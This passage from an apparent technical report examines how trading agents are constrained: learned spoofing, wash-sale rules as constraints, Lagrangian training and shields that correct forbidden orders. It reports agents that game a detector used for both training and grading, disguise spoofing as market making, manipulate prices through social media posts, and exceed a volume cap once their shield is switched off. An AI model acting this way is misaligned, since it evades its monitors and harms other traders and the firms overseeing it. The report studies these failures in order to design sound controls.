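The table also shows how much the comparison depends on order size. The $61,764 in Byrd's main results comes from runs with bids of 2,500 shares, while the score of 0.755 is an average over all six sizes tested. Reranking cost 82% of the profit compared with the most profitable unconstrained learner, but less than 8% compared with the learner that made 750-share bids. Compared with that second learner, it also reduced the harm to the order-book traders by only about a quarter. Byrd does not give the size of the guided agents' bids, so a guided agent could be an honest trader with a good strategy or something like a spoofer that uses small orders.

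The honest explanation is plausible. Neither of Byrd's honest benchmarks ever placed a passive bid, so neither could profit from buying below the market price. An agent that placed such bids and let them fill might earn far more than $517, and the order-book traders might lose money by reacting to its bids even though the bids were genuine. The guided agents also avoided the unconstrained learner's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when sham bids filled by accident. An honest script that used passive bids would have been a fairer benchmark.

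The detector score can't show whether the agents stopped spoofing, because Byrd used the same detector to train and grade them. Training rewarded a low score, which an agent could get by not spoofing, by spoofing in a rhythm that the script never used, or by sending enough harmless messages between episodes of spoofing to lower the average. *The Agentic Regulator* summarizes the evidence accurately when it describes the guidance as "significantly reducing the appearance of such behaviors".

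A second detector, trained on different spoofing scripts and kept out of the agent's training, would be a better test of the agent. Another option is to keep retraining the detector as the agent adapts. *The Agentic Regulator* recounts an earlier study in which a trading model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, until a detector trained alongside it forced it to make markets without spoofing. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together. These would also have to deal with false alarms, which are a much bigger problem when spoofing is rare.

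### Removing the action

The only learning agent in the study that certainly did not spoof was the one that could not cancel orders. It also had no passive bids, so it could not place a sham order. These limits do not depend on the detector, the Q-values or the length of training. An agent that is only discouraged from an action can still take it when the profit is high enough or the detector is wrong.

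The cost of that certainty depends on how much of the guided agents' $21,871 came from undetected spoofing, which is unknown. If none of it did, taking away the actions eliminated 98% of a legitimate profit. If most of it did, the developer gave up very little that the agent was entitled to earn.

A narrower ban might have fewer drawbacks. Byrd's spoofing script places its sham bids only while it holds stock, and an agent meant to hold one fixed quantity has little honest reason to bid for more once it has that quantity. A developer could forbid new bids whenever the agent holds stock and cancel any open bids as soon as it buys. The agent could still buy passively when it holds no stock. Checking this rule requires only the agent's holdings and open orders, so a shield could enforce it before each message leaves the firm. Byrd did not test such a rule, and it would not suit a market maker,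 which has to bid while holding stock.

Preventing an agent from cancelling orders doesn't prevent other kinds of manipulation. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained could only buy and sell, and it still learned a profitable way to move the price.

Fines also discourage manipulation in models where they are certain and immediate. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled trading as a small grid in which a trader moves towards a target portfolio and poor liquidity blocks one square. A manipulative purchase moves this obstacle. When every step costs 1, a trader in one position can reach the target in two manipulative steps or four honest ones. Raising the cost of a manipulative step to 4.53 made only honest steps optimal, because four honest steps then cost less than one manipulative step. Making the manipulation unreliable was less effective. Even when it moved the obstacle only 10%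 of the time, manipulative steps remained among the best choices in several positions, although mostly where an honest step in the same direction would have worked just as well.

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, reached a similar result for an investor whose strategy includes spoofing from the start. The investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises.

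### When spoofing is the best strategy in a real order book

Byrd trained one kind of agent in one simulated market. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas took a more general approach in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, which found that conditions on Nasdaq favour learned spoofing. They worked out when spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker, and therefore when any algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof. In the 2023 version, they call it the first study of whether algorithms will learn to spoof, although Byrd had published a year earlier. Their paper adds a set of conditions that anyone can check against order book data.

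*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a thesis that develops the model further, gives the algorithm seven actions. It can place a small or a large limit order on either side of the book, buy or sell immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step. No single action is manipulative, but manipulation occurs when an algorithm that already holds stock places a large bid, which tilts the book towards buyers, and then offers stock for sale at the next step.

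The tilt is profitable because it makes the sale more likely. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, an offer to sell Cisco shares at the best ask had a 0.9% chance of filling within one second when sellers dominated the book, and a 3.8% chance when buyers did. For Amazon the figures were 10% and 19%. The risk is that the large bid fills and leaves the algorithm with even more stock. The model includes a penalty for this risk, αq², where q is the holding and α is the market maker's aversion to holding stock. In all six stocks that García Arenas examined, manipulation was optimal for some values of α. It became more common as α fell and disappeared when α was high enough. A developer could therefore make an agent less manipulative without a detector by raising its penalty for holding stock.

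The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy, which real learners often fail to do, and that no more than one unit of the large bid can fill. The fill rates also come from days when other traders' orders had unbalanced the order book. If traders learned that many of the large bids were shams, they would react to them less.

Liquidity may also limit the problem. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues trained a spoofer in simulated markets and found that it made much less money where a market maker kept a dense ladder of orders close to the stock's underlying value. The agent could not choose whether to spoof, because it placed a 200-unit sham bid every time it entered the market and learned only what price to ask for its own stock.

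García Arenas also separates spoofing from other uses of a large order by comparing the algorithm's expected future payoff if the large bid fills with its payoff if the bid does not. Sometimes the algorithm does better when the bid fills, because it can resell the stock quickly while the order book is still imbalanced. García Arenas counts the order as spoofing only when the algorithm does better if the bid does not fill. This test is a measurable proxy for the intent to cancel, based on the agent's own expected payoffs rather than a guess from a pattern of messages. A similar calculation for Byrd's guided agents could show whether their passive bids were genuine.

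Agents that can do more than trade may be able to manipulate prices without sham orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a follow-up by Byrd, a learning trader also controlled social media posts that a second trading program used as its signal to buy or sell. The study reports that the trader learned to use its posts to move the price and increase its reward. Removing its ability to cancel orders would not have prevented this.

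## The tax rule on wash sales as a constraint on automated investing

Byrd's detector had to infer spoofing from patterns in an agent's messages. A program can check the US tax rule on wash sales far more exactly, because the rule depends mainly on dates, prices and quantities that investors already record. Unlike a wash trade, a wash sale is lawful and only has a tax cost, so a developer has to decide whether an automated investor should always avoid that cost or sometimes pay it.

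### A postponed deduction

The wash sale rule, section 1091 of the Internal Revenue Code, denies the deduction for a loss if the investor acquires "substantially identical" securities within 30 days before or after the sale. The accounting firm KPMG explains that without such a rule, investors could record a loss for tax purposes while their economic position stayed the same.

Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at $50, sells them at $40 and buys 100 back at $41 two weeks later. The $1,000 loss is not deductible, but the new shares get a higher cost basis, which is the amount the investor subtracts from a later sale price to find the taxable gain. The statute takes the basis of the old shares and adds the difference between the repurchase price and the sale price:

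$50 + ($41 − $40) = $51 per share

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, describes the same calculation differently in *Publication 550*, adding the disallowed loss, here $10 per share, to the $41 that the new shares cost.

If the investor later sells the new shares at $60, the taxable gain is $9 per share, or $900. Without section 1091, the investor would have deducted $1,000 for the first sale and reported a gain of $1,900 on the second, for the same net gain of $900. The rule therefore postpones the tax benefit of the loss. It doesn't prohibit or fine the sale or the repurchase, but the investor must report the wash sale and cannot deduct the loss that year.

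The investor permanently loses the benefit by buying the replacement shares in an individual retirement account (IRA). The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 1040)* (2025) exclude such purchases from the increase in basis, so the $1,000 never reduces anyone's tax.

The rule exempts securities dealers for losses in the ordinary course of their business. It covers options to buy or sell stock, as well as digital tokens that count as securities for tax purposes, but not losses on commodity futures or foreign currencies.

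### Two conditions on dates

An agent that never wants to cause a wash sale has to satisfy two conditions:

1. It does not buy an asset within 30 days after selling that asset at a loss.
2. It does not sell an asset at a loss within 30 days after buying it.

To write these as a constraint, let buy(i, t) equal 1 if the agent buys asset i on day t, and 0 otherwise. Let loss(i, s) equal 1 if it sells any of asset i at a loss on day s. Then for every asset:

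buy(i, t) + loss(i, s) ≤ 1 whenever |t − s| ≤ 30

The constraint covers purchases both before and after a sale at a loss, but the agent does not have to predict its own future trades. It can check each new trade against its past trades, because a wash sale is complete only when the second of the two trades is made. The purchase of the shares being sold does not count, because those shares cannot replace themselves. Without this exception, an agent that bought a stock once could not sell it at a loss for a month afterward.

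Whether a sale makes a loss depends on which shares the agent sells. Investors track their shares in tax lots, which are blocks bought on the same date at the same price. An agent might own one lot with a basis of $50 per share and another with a basis of $35. At a price of $40, selling the first lot makes a loss and selling the second makes a gain, so only the first sale can be a wash sale.

The program must also use the adjusted basis. In the earlier example, the investor paid $41 for the new shares, but their basis is $51. If the price is $45, a program that uses the purchase price will calculate a gain of $4 per share and allow the sale. But for tax purposes, the sale is a loss of $6 per share and starts another 30-day window.

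### Adding recent trades to the state

An agent cannot check these conditions from current prices and holdings alone. Two accounts might each have $4,100 in cash and no shares when a stock costs $41, but one sold 100 shares of that stock at a loss ten days ago and the other has never owned it. Buying 100 shares now would postpone a deduction in the first account but not in the second, yet a policy that receives only prices and holdings must act the same way in both. If training included a penalty for wash sales, the penalty would appear random to the agent, which would learn a compromise that was wrong for both accounts.

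Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. A developer can satisfy this assumption by adding two counters per asset, one for the days since the last purchase and one for the days since the last loss sale. Each counter returns to zero after the relevant trade and stops at 31, when the trade no longer matters. The counters must count calendar days, so they rise by three from Friday to Monday. An agent that counted 30 trading days instead would wait about six weeks.

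Two counters with 32 possible values each have 1,024 combinations for one asset and about 10³⁰ for ten. That is far too many for a table of Q-values like Byrd's, but a neural network needs only two extra inputs per asset, or 20 in total.

The counters and the dates of the tax lots are enough to enforce a ban. Calculating the tax cost takes more information, because replacing only some of the shares sold disallows only part of the loss. In one of the IRS's examples, an investor sells 100 shares at a total loss of $1,000 after buying 75 replacement shares in the previous 30 days. The investor can't deduct the $750 loss on 75 of the shares sold but can deduct the remaining $250. The state must therefore include the size of each recent purchase and loss sale as well as its date.

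The system described in *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) has most of the information needed to check for wash sales but does not do so. It uses reinforcement learning to recommend trades to individual investors, though it has no real users yet. It stores the date, cost and quantity of every tax lot, and in one example it holds back a sale because the shares will qualify for a lower tax rate in 26 days. Records of the lots an investor still owns would not show shares sold at a loss last week, but the system also logs every trade, so it could check for wash sales.

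One of its goals is tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce tax. In one example of this, an investor holds 30 shares bought at $237.97 each and now worth $190.38 each. Pishehvar gives the after-tax result of selling as a loss of $1,428, the full loss with no tax saving. At the investor's 35% rate, a deduction could be worth about $500. An agent that gives the deduction no value has no reason to protect it from a wash sale.

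The opposite mistake, leaving section 1091 out of the simulator, would probably do more harm. An agent rewarded for harvested losses could then sell at $40, buy back at once and collect the reward without changing its position, even though the rule exists to remove the tax benefit of such trades.

### How optimisers handle buy-or-sell choices

Many automated investors calculate their trades with an optimiser instead of learning a policy. Moehle, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Aware Portfolio Construction via Convex Optimization*, added tax to a standard method that maximises:

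expected return − risk penalty − trading cost − tax

The tax per dollar sold from a tax lot is ρ(1 − b/p), where ρ is the tax rate, b is the lot's basis and p is the current price. The tax rates are the highest US rates at the time, 40.8% for shares held for a year or less and 23.8% for shares held longer. For the shares bought at $50 and sold at $40 within a year, the formula gives 0.408 × (1 − 50/40) = −0.102, so selling $4,000 worth cuts the tax bill by $408. When the optimiser sells an asset, it sells the lot with the lowest tax per dollar first.

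This tax term makes the problem much harder because it isn't convex, and fast solvers rely on convexity. A cost is convex if the cost of a point halfway between two choices is never above the average of their costs. Selling $4,000 of the stock changes the tax by −$408 and buying $4,000 changes it by zero, for an average of −$204. Doing nothing is halfway between them, but it changes the tax by zero, which is above that average. Fixing a yes/no variable for each asset, which sets whether to buy or sell it, makes the problem convex again.

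With hundreds of assets, there are too many combinations of yes/no trading choices to try them all. A mixed-integer solver searches them systematically and rules out large groups at once, but in tests by Moehle and colleagues it did not finish within five minutes in 179 of 744 cases. Their faster method solves two convex problems. The first replaces each asset's nonconvex cost curve with the closest convex curve below it. The program uses the solution to set a probability of buying or selling each asset, then draws the yes/no choices from these probabilities. The second convex problem is the original problem with those choices fixed. The method takes less than a second. It found a provably optimal answer, within the solver's accuracy, in 678 of the 744 cases, and its result was never more than a few hundredths of a percent of the account's value below the best possible.

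Their optimiser does not need the 30-day constraint because it trades on the first business day more than 31 days after its previous trades and never buys and sells the same asset on the same day. Any purchase and sale of the same asset are therefore too far apart to form a wash sale. Bradford (2015), in *Foundations for Wash Sales*, suggested a similar rule, with at least 31 days between trades in each security, and noted that it would not suit many portfolios. An investor who follows such a rule cannot harvest a loss in the middle of the month if the price recovers before the next trading date.

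An optimiser that trades daily would need a constraint like this for each asset:

purchases ≤ M·z and loss sales ≤ M·(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1

M is a number larger than any possible trade. The optimiser can buy if z is 1 and sell at a loss if z is 0. A loss sale in the past 30 days fixes z at 0, and a purchase in that period fixes it at 1, apart from the exception for selling those same shares. The agent already needs a record of these trades in its state, and using it to fix z makes the optimiser's problem smaller.

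Trading once a month does not guarantee the same protection. In *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026) rebalance on the last trading day of each month. In 2026 the last trading days of January and February were 28 days apart, so selling a security at a loss on the January date and buying it back on the February date would be a wash sale. They include trading costs in the optimisation but account for tax only when they evaluate the results.

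### Wealthfront's promise to monitor

Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser that managed over $11 billion in 2018, offered its clients tax-loss harvesting. From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, its published description of the service said it "monitors all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid transactions that might trigger a wash sale. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found this false because nobody had programmed the software to do that monitoring.

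At least 31% of accounts in the harvesting programme had some wash sales during that period. According to the order, wash sales represented about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested for clients from the start of 2014 to the end of 2016. The two figures cover different periods, and the order's wording doesn't make clear whether the second counts transactions or dollars. Still, they suggest that many accounts had wash sales but that these affected only a small part of the benefit. The software would therefore look much worse if judged by whether an account had ever had a wash sale than by how much tax benefit it had postponed.

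The order names two causes, rebalancing and trades that clients had requested. Rebalancing returns a portfolio to its target mix, often by buying one asset and selling another, so it can easily reverse a recent harvest. Unrelated trades will also sometimes fall within 30 days of each other. For one purchase and one sale of the same stock on random days of a year, the chance is 16%. Bradford calculated that with 14 purchases and 14 sales on random trading days, a purchase and a sale are more likely than not to share a date. Such a pair is a wash sale only if the sale also makes a loss, but an automated account that trades often will produce some wash sales by accident.

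A check inside the harvesting program would not have caught these trades. To catch them, a check would have to cover every order for the account, including those from the rebalancing program and the client. An adviser could hardly refuse a client who wanted to sell shares to pay a bill, so a warning with the estimated tax cost would be more suitable than blocking the order.

Wealthfront agreed to a $250,000 penalty, a censure and an order to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also covered its retweets of favourable posts and its payments to bloggers for new clients, and the order does not specify how much related to wash sales. The wash-sale offence was falsely telling clients that software monitored for such sales, which were themselves lawful. The main fraud provision that the SEC applied requires only negligence. A firm can therefore create legal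 risk by describing a compliance feature as more complete than it is.

### Where the encoding fails

The constraint applies only to asset i, but the law also covers anything "substantially identical" to it. Kiplinger's *The Wash Sale Rule* notes that neither Congress nor the IRS has defined the term, and that the IRS tells investors to consider all the facts and circumstances. Shares of two different companies are ordinarily not substantially identical. A company's preferred stock can be substantially identical to its common stock if, among other things, it converts into common stock, has the same voting rights and trades close to the conversion price.

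A program needs a table of which assets count as the same, and someone has to fill in the doubtful entries. For automated investors, the most important of these are index funds. Schwab's *Watch Out for Wash Sales* suggests that an investor who sells a fund at a loss could buy one with similar but not identical holdings, such as a fund that tracks the Russell 1000. Two funds from different companies that track the same index are a harder case, and the wash-sale guidance in *Publication 550* does not mention them. The cautious choice is to treat them as identical, which means giving up some chances to harvest losses.

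The rule also applies to accounts that the program has no data on. Schwab warns that it covers an investor's accounts at other brokers, IRAs and a spouse's accounts. Even if an agent follows its constraint perfectly, the investor may lose the deduction because a spouse bought the same fund. If the other account is an IRA, the deduction may be lost permanently. Clients can report their outside holdings, but those records may be weeks old.

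The tax forms that brokers issue are an incomplete test of whether an agent avoids wash sales. Brokers generally have to report a wash sale only if the investor bought the replacement in the same account and it had the same CUSIP number, a code that identifies a security. The IRS states that investors cannot deduct the loss even if the form does not show the wash sale. An agent could therefore repeatedly buy replacements in a second account without any wash sales appearing on the forms.

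Many investors have their dividends reinvested automatically, and these small purchases count under the wash sale rule even though the agent did not order them. If an investor sells 100 shares at a loss of $10 each and a dividend buys two more shares a week later, the investor must postpone deducting the loss on two shares. That is only $20 of the $1,000 loss, but a yes/no constraint would count it as a complete failure. The agent can avoid this by having dividends paid in cash.

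Options are harder to control. An investor who sells a put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares to the investor at a fixed price. As Bradford points out, the buyer may use that right within 30 days after the investor sold the same stock at a loss, and the resulting purchase can make the earlier sale a wash sale. Checking the agent's stock orders would not prevent this purchase, because the agent did not order it. The agent would have to avoid selling put options that could force such a purchase.

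### Banning wash sales or pricing them

The law allows investors to make a wash sale and accept the tax result, so an agent that does so for a larger profit has followed the law. Adding a penalty to the reward therefore avoids the flaw it had in earlier cases, where the agent would still break the law whenever the profit was large enough.

The right price can vary a great deal. The table below continues the example of the investor who sold 100 shares at a loss of $1,000 after holding them for less than a year. It uses the tax rates from Moehle and colleagues, an interest rate of 5%, and the assumption that the investor has enough short-term gains to use the deduction immediately.

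| What happens to the replacement shares | Tax saved by the loss | Cost of the wash sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the same tax year at the short-term rate | $408, with no delay | $0 |
| Sold the next tax year at the short-term rate | $408, a year late | $19 |
| Sold the next tax year at the long-term rate | $238, a year late | $181 |
| Bought in an IRA | None | $408 |

The third row is expensive because the time the investor held the old shares counts towards the holding period of the new ones. The new shares may therefore qualify for the long-term rate sooner, and the extra basis then offsets a gain taxed at a lower rate. In this case the rule both postpones and reduces the tax benefit of the loss.

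Suppose the agent expects to make an extra $100 after tax by buying the shares back now instead of waiting. Buying now is the better choice only in the first two of the four rows. Under a ban, the agent would give up the profit in all four, while with a fixed penalty of $50 it would buy in all four. An agent can do better by estimating the cost of each trade, but it has to guess when the investor will sell the replacement shares.

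Pricing in the tax cost of a wash sale also makes the optimisation problem harder to solve than a ban does, since a ban only removes the option to buy. If the agent has sold 100 shares at a loss, the first 100 it buys back carry a tax cost and any further shares do not. The average tax cost per share therefore falls as the purchase grows beyond 100 shares, which makes the problem non-convex again. Charging the cost on every share would simplify the problem, but it would discourage large purchases too much.

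A ban does little harm when a close substitute is available. An investor who sells one broad stock fund and buys another keeps most of the same market exposure, and so loses little by waiting 31 days to return to the first fund. A ban does more harm with a single company's stock, which may have no good substitute. For such stocks, pricing is probably the better default in taxable accounts, with a ban on replacement purchases in any IRA that the agent controls.

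If a firm has promised its clients to avoid wash sales, its agent breaks that promise by accepting one, even for a good reason. Wealthfront's statement covered only the accounts it managed, so better software could have made the statement true, at least for the trades the software controlled. No adviser could truthfully promise to prevent every wash sale, because clients can always cause one by trading at another broker.

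## An execution agent whose forbidden orders are corrected before they are sent

An investor may choose to accept the tax consequences of a wash sale, but a firm that bans self-trades or caps the size of its orders needs every order to comply. A developer can train an agent to follow such rules, or add a step that corrects its forbidden orders before they are sent. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) used both methods on an agent that sells a large block of shares, and they report no violations in 100 simulated trading days.

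### Turning a limit into a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates what an agent should maximise from what it must limit. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for an order that breaks a rule and 0 for any other order. The problem is to find the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Both totals usually include a discount factor. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the framework to Altman's 1999 work.

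The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the reward and the cost in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a price on each unit of cost. The agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the cost, and the program adjusts the price after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. With reward shaping, Byrd had to choose the formula for the deduction in advance, whereas here training sets the weight.

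Suppose each oversized order saves an agent $33, the agent would send two a day if they were free, and the limit is an average of 0.5 a day. The price starts at zero and α is $4. Each day with two oversized orders is 1.5 over the limit and raises the price by $6, so after six days the price is $36 and the agent stops. The price then falls by $2 a day. Two days later it is $32, and the agent sends two more oversized orders, which raises the price to $38. From then on, the agent breaks the rule every fourth day by sending two oversized orders, though its average is exactly the 0.5 a day that the limit allows.

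An average of this kind suits a budget. For example, CME Group's benchmark of 50 messages per fill in corn futures fits the framework if each message counts as 1, each fill counts as −50 and the limit is zero. A ban on self-trades is different because it applies to every trade. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "hard constraints" separately from "cost budgets" for this reason.

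A developer could set the limit for self-trades to zero. The price could then never fall, because the number of violations cannot be negative. In the example, it would rise by $8 a day for five days and stay at $40, and the agent would never send another oversized order. Real agents respond less neatly, because a neural network that chooses its actions partly at random may keep a small probability of a forbidden one. A burst of violations early in training could also leave the price permanently too high. Lagrangian training is guaranteed to reach the best policy, but according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this guarantee applies in the limit of infinite data.

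The swings in the example also occur in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a Lagrange multiplier, the weight placed on violations, that reacts late and then overshoots. They made the multiplier respond to the current violation, its rate of change and the accumulated total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, object that this correction is very sensitive to its settings. Their own method also estimates the disturbances that push violations away from their intended level, and it cut the rate of violations by up to 74% on standard test tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state and adds an immediate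 penalty that acts before the multiplier catches up. These methods make violations rarer, but none can rule out a violation in the next order.

### Replacing a forbidden action

A shield checks the action itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from software verification. The shield can come before the agent, giving it a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, replacing an action only if it is unsafe. Either way, it has to look ahead. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore needs at least a rough model of what can happen next, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

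*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and removes the actions above a chosen threshold. In a small grid world with patches of lava, an agent without a shield learned its task reasonably well but broke the safety rule throughout training. Agents with a shield broke it only a few times, which could still happen because the thresholds allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%.

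An order book has far too many states for such a calculation, and an order's size and price are numbers, not items on a short list. Shields for such actions usually use projection, which *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) helped to establish. If the agent proposes action a, the shield sends the permitted action x that minimises:

‖x − a‖²

This is the squared distance between the two actions. With a limit of 1,000 shares, a proposal to sell 1,500 becomes an order to sell 1,000.

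A proposal to sell 15,000 also becomes an order for 1,000 and earns the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that this proposal was further over the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Penalizing the agent more for larger corrections helped in most of their tests. The exception was a navigation task where the best route runs close to the obstacles. There, the penalty slightly reduced the performance of one of the two learning methods. The penalty may cause the same problem with a volume cap, because the best order will often be exactly at the cap.

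Projection also fails if no action is permitted. The shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) works only inside a set of states that its method has certified. Elsewhere the program ends or resets the run, but a market can't be reset. The lack of a permitted action is not a serious problem for most trading rules, since sending no order is always permitted, but it becomes one if the agent must also finish a sale by a deadline.

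### One order through the shield

Borjigin and He gave their agent 100,000 shares to sell in a simulated trading day of 390 minutes. They used ABIDES, the simulator in which Byrd's agent learned to spoof, and set up two exchanges that trade the same stock. The other participants were 1,000 random traders, 100 value investors, ten momentum traders and one market maker on each exchange.

Every minute, the agent chooses how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept. It learned over 4,000 simulated days by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts a policy's action probabilities in small steps. Its reward is based on implementation shortfall, the difference between what the shares were worth at the starting price and what the sale brought in.

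The agent may not sell more than 10% of an exchange's volume in any minute, price an order more than a set percentage below the market (0.5% in the paper's example), or trade with itself. The paper presents the volume and price limits as regulatory requirements, but both are best seen as a firm's own policy. The paper calls the price limit a "stricter internal rule" and notes that traders sometimes have to exceed their usual share of volume to finish an order.

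Suppose recent volume on one exchange is 10,000 shares a minute and the best bid is $50. The agent proposes to sell 1,500 shares at $49 or better. The shield makes two corrections:

- It cuts the quantity to 10% of 10,000, which is 1,000 shares.
- It raises the lowest acceptable price to $50 × 0.995 = $49.75.

If buyers want 600 shares at $50, 300 at $49.80 and 500 at $49.60, the corrected order sells 900 shares and leaves 100 on offer at $49.75. The original order would have sold 1,400 at once. In the next minute, the agent receives the reward and market state that result from the corrected order.

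Each limit applies to one number, so cutting each number to its limit gives the nearest permitted order. For a cap on the total across both exchanges, Borjigin and He suggest reducing all the quantities in proportion, which may not give the nearest permitted order. With a joint cap of 1,000, proposals of 900 and 600 would become 600 and 400, but the nearest permitted pair is 650 and 350.

During training, the agent also receives a penalty of $0.005 times the size of any violation it proposes, even though the shield stops the violation. Markgraf and colleagues recommend this kind of penalty. Although the paper formulates the problem as a CMDP, the agent does not learn the penalty rate, which is fixed.

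The published penalties are hard to reconcile with the results. At $50 a share, the whole order is worth $5 million, and the shielded agent's average cost of 2.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent) comes to $1,075. The penalty for unsold shares is $0.001 each, or $100 for the order. If the reward is in dollars, the agent would earn a higher reward by selling nothing. It sold everything, so the reward it trained on was probably on a different scale, and a developer should not copy the published penalties.

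### The results over 100 days

Borjigin and He tested the trained agent against three simple strategies and an agent without a shield. TWAP sells at a steady rate all day, VWAP sells more when the market is expected to be busy, and the "greedy" strategy sends everything at once as a market order. Every strategy sold all the shares.

| Strategy | Average cost (basis points) | Standard deviation | Highest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
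|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| VWAP | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| TWAP | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Greedy | 5.50 | 4.5 | About 100% | 0 |

The last row of the table cannot be right, because it lists no violations for the greedy strategy, which took about 100% of the volume under a 10% cap. Either Borjigin and He did not count violations for the simple strategies or the counter did not work. The error makes the column of zeros less convincing, but it doesn't overturn the main result, because the shielded agent's maximum of 9.8% is separate evidence that it stayed under the cap. It is also unclear how much 100 days without violations can prove.

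The shield appears to cost very little. The difference of 0.10 basis points is $50 on a $5 million order, and it was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3). However, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.29 basis points, so the data are compatible with a cost nearly three times as large. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow to be ordinary intervals for these averages. With a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days, the shielded agent's interval should be about ±0.35, but the paper reports ±0.10.

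The comparison also leaves out part of the cost of the rule, because the agent without a shield still paid penalties in training for breaking the 10% cap. A better comparison comes from another test, in which Borjigin and He varied the cap for the shielded agent:

| Volume cap | Average cost (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.15 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.85 |

Lowering the cap from 50% to 10% cost 0.30 basis points, three times the difference the paper calls negligible. Lowering it to 5% cost another 1.35 basis points. Compliance added little cost in the main test mostly because the 10% cap seldom mattered. The agent without a shield made about 780 decisions a day, one per minute on each exchange, and broke a rule in only 1.7 of them.

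The cap mattered more in a thinner market, with half as many random traders and market makers. The shielded agent's cost rose to 3.1 basis points, compared with 3.0 for the unshielded agent, which often took 15–20% of the volume to finish on time. The paper calls this 0.1-point gap an inherent trade-off, although it treats the same gap in the main test as evidence that there is no trade-off. The researchers did not test a market too thin for the agent to finish within the cap. Under a 10% cap, selling 100,000 shares requires at least a million shares of market volume. If fewer trade, the shield will always keep the agent within the cap and leave some shares unsold.

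In another test, messages took 500 milliseconds to travel each way instead of 50. The shielded agent's cost rose to about 2.55 basis points, while VWAP's stayed at about 2.4. By these figures the agent did worse than VWAP, though the paper states that it still beat the simple strategies "by a clear margin". The paper also argues that delays do not affect the shield because it runs on the agent's side of the connection, but the shield still receives market data late. If the best bid has risen from $50 to $50.40 by the time an order with a limit of $49.75 arrives, the limit is 1.3% below the bid instead of 0.5%.

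### Switching off the shield

Borjigin and He also turned the shield off partway through some runs. In one of these runs, volume on one exchange suddenly jumped, and the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume. They describe the agent as immediately exploiting its new freedom.

A simpler explanation is that the penalties in training had not taught the agent to obey the cap, and its clean record depended on the shield. The agent was evaluated after training, so its policy presumably did not change when the shield was turned off. If so, it would have proposed the same oversized order with the shield on, and the shield would have cut the order to 10%.

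A firm therefore has to plan for the shield to fail. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, recommends limits on order size at the trader, the broker and the exchange, so that one failure does not remove them all. It also recommends that a system block orders in any instrument without a size limit. A firm could apply the same principle by blocking all new orders when the shield is off or has no current data. It should still let cancellations through, because otherwise the agent may be stuck with orders it is trying to cancel.

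### Ten per cent of an unknown volume

A more basic problem with the volume cap is that nobody knows how many shares will trade in a minute until the minute is over. Borjigin and He define the cap using an estimate of the minute's volume, which their shield bases on recent volume. If the shield expects 10,000 shares to trade, it allows the agent to sell 1,000, or 10%. If only 6,000 trade, including the agent's 1,000, the agent has taken 16.7% of the volume and broken the rule, even though the shield's calculations were correct.

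Borjigin and He do not specify whether they calculated the highest share in the test, 9.8%, from actual volume or from the same estimates the shield used. The figure shows how much relying on estimates mattered only if they used actual volume. Otherwise, it shows only that the shield calculated correctly.

A firm could leave a margin for error. With a limit of 6% of expected volume, the agent could sell 600 shares in the example, which would be exactly 10% of the volume if only 6,000 shares traded. If fewer traded, selling all 600 would still exceed the cap.

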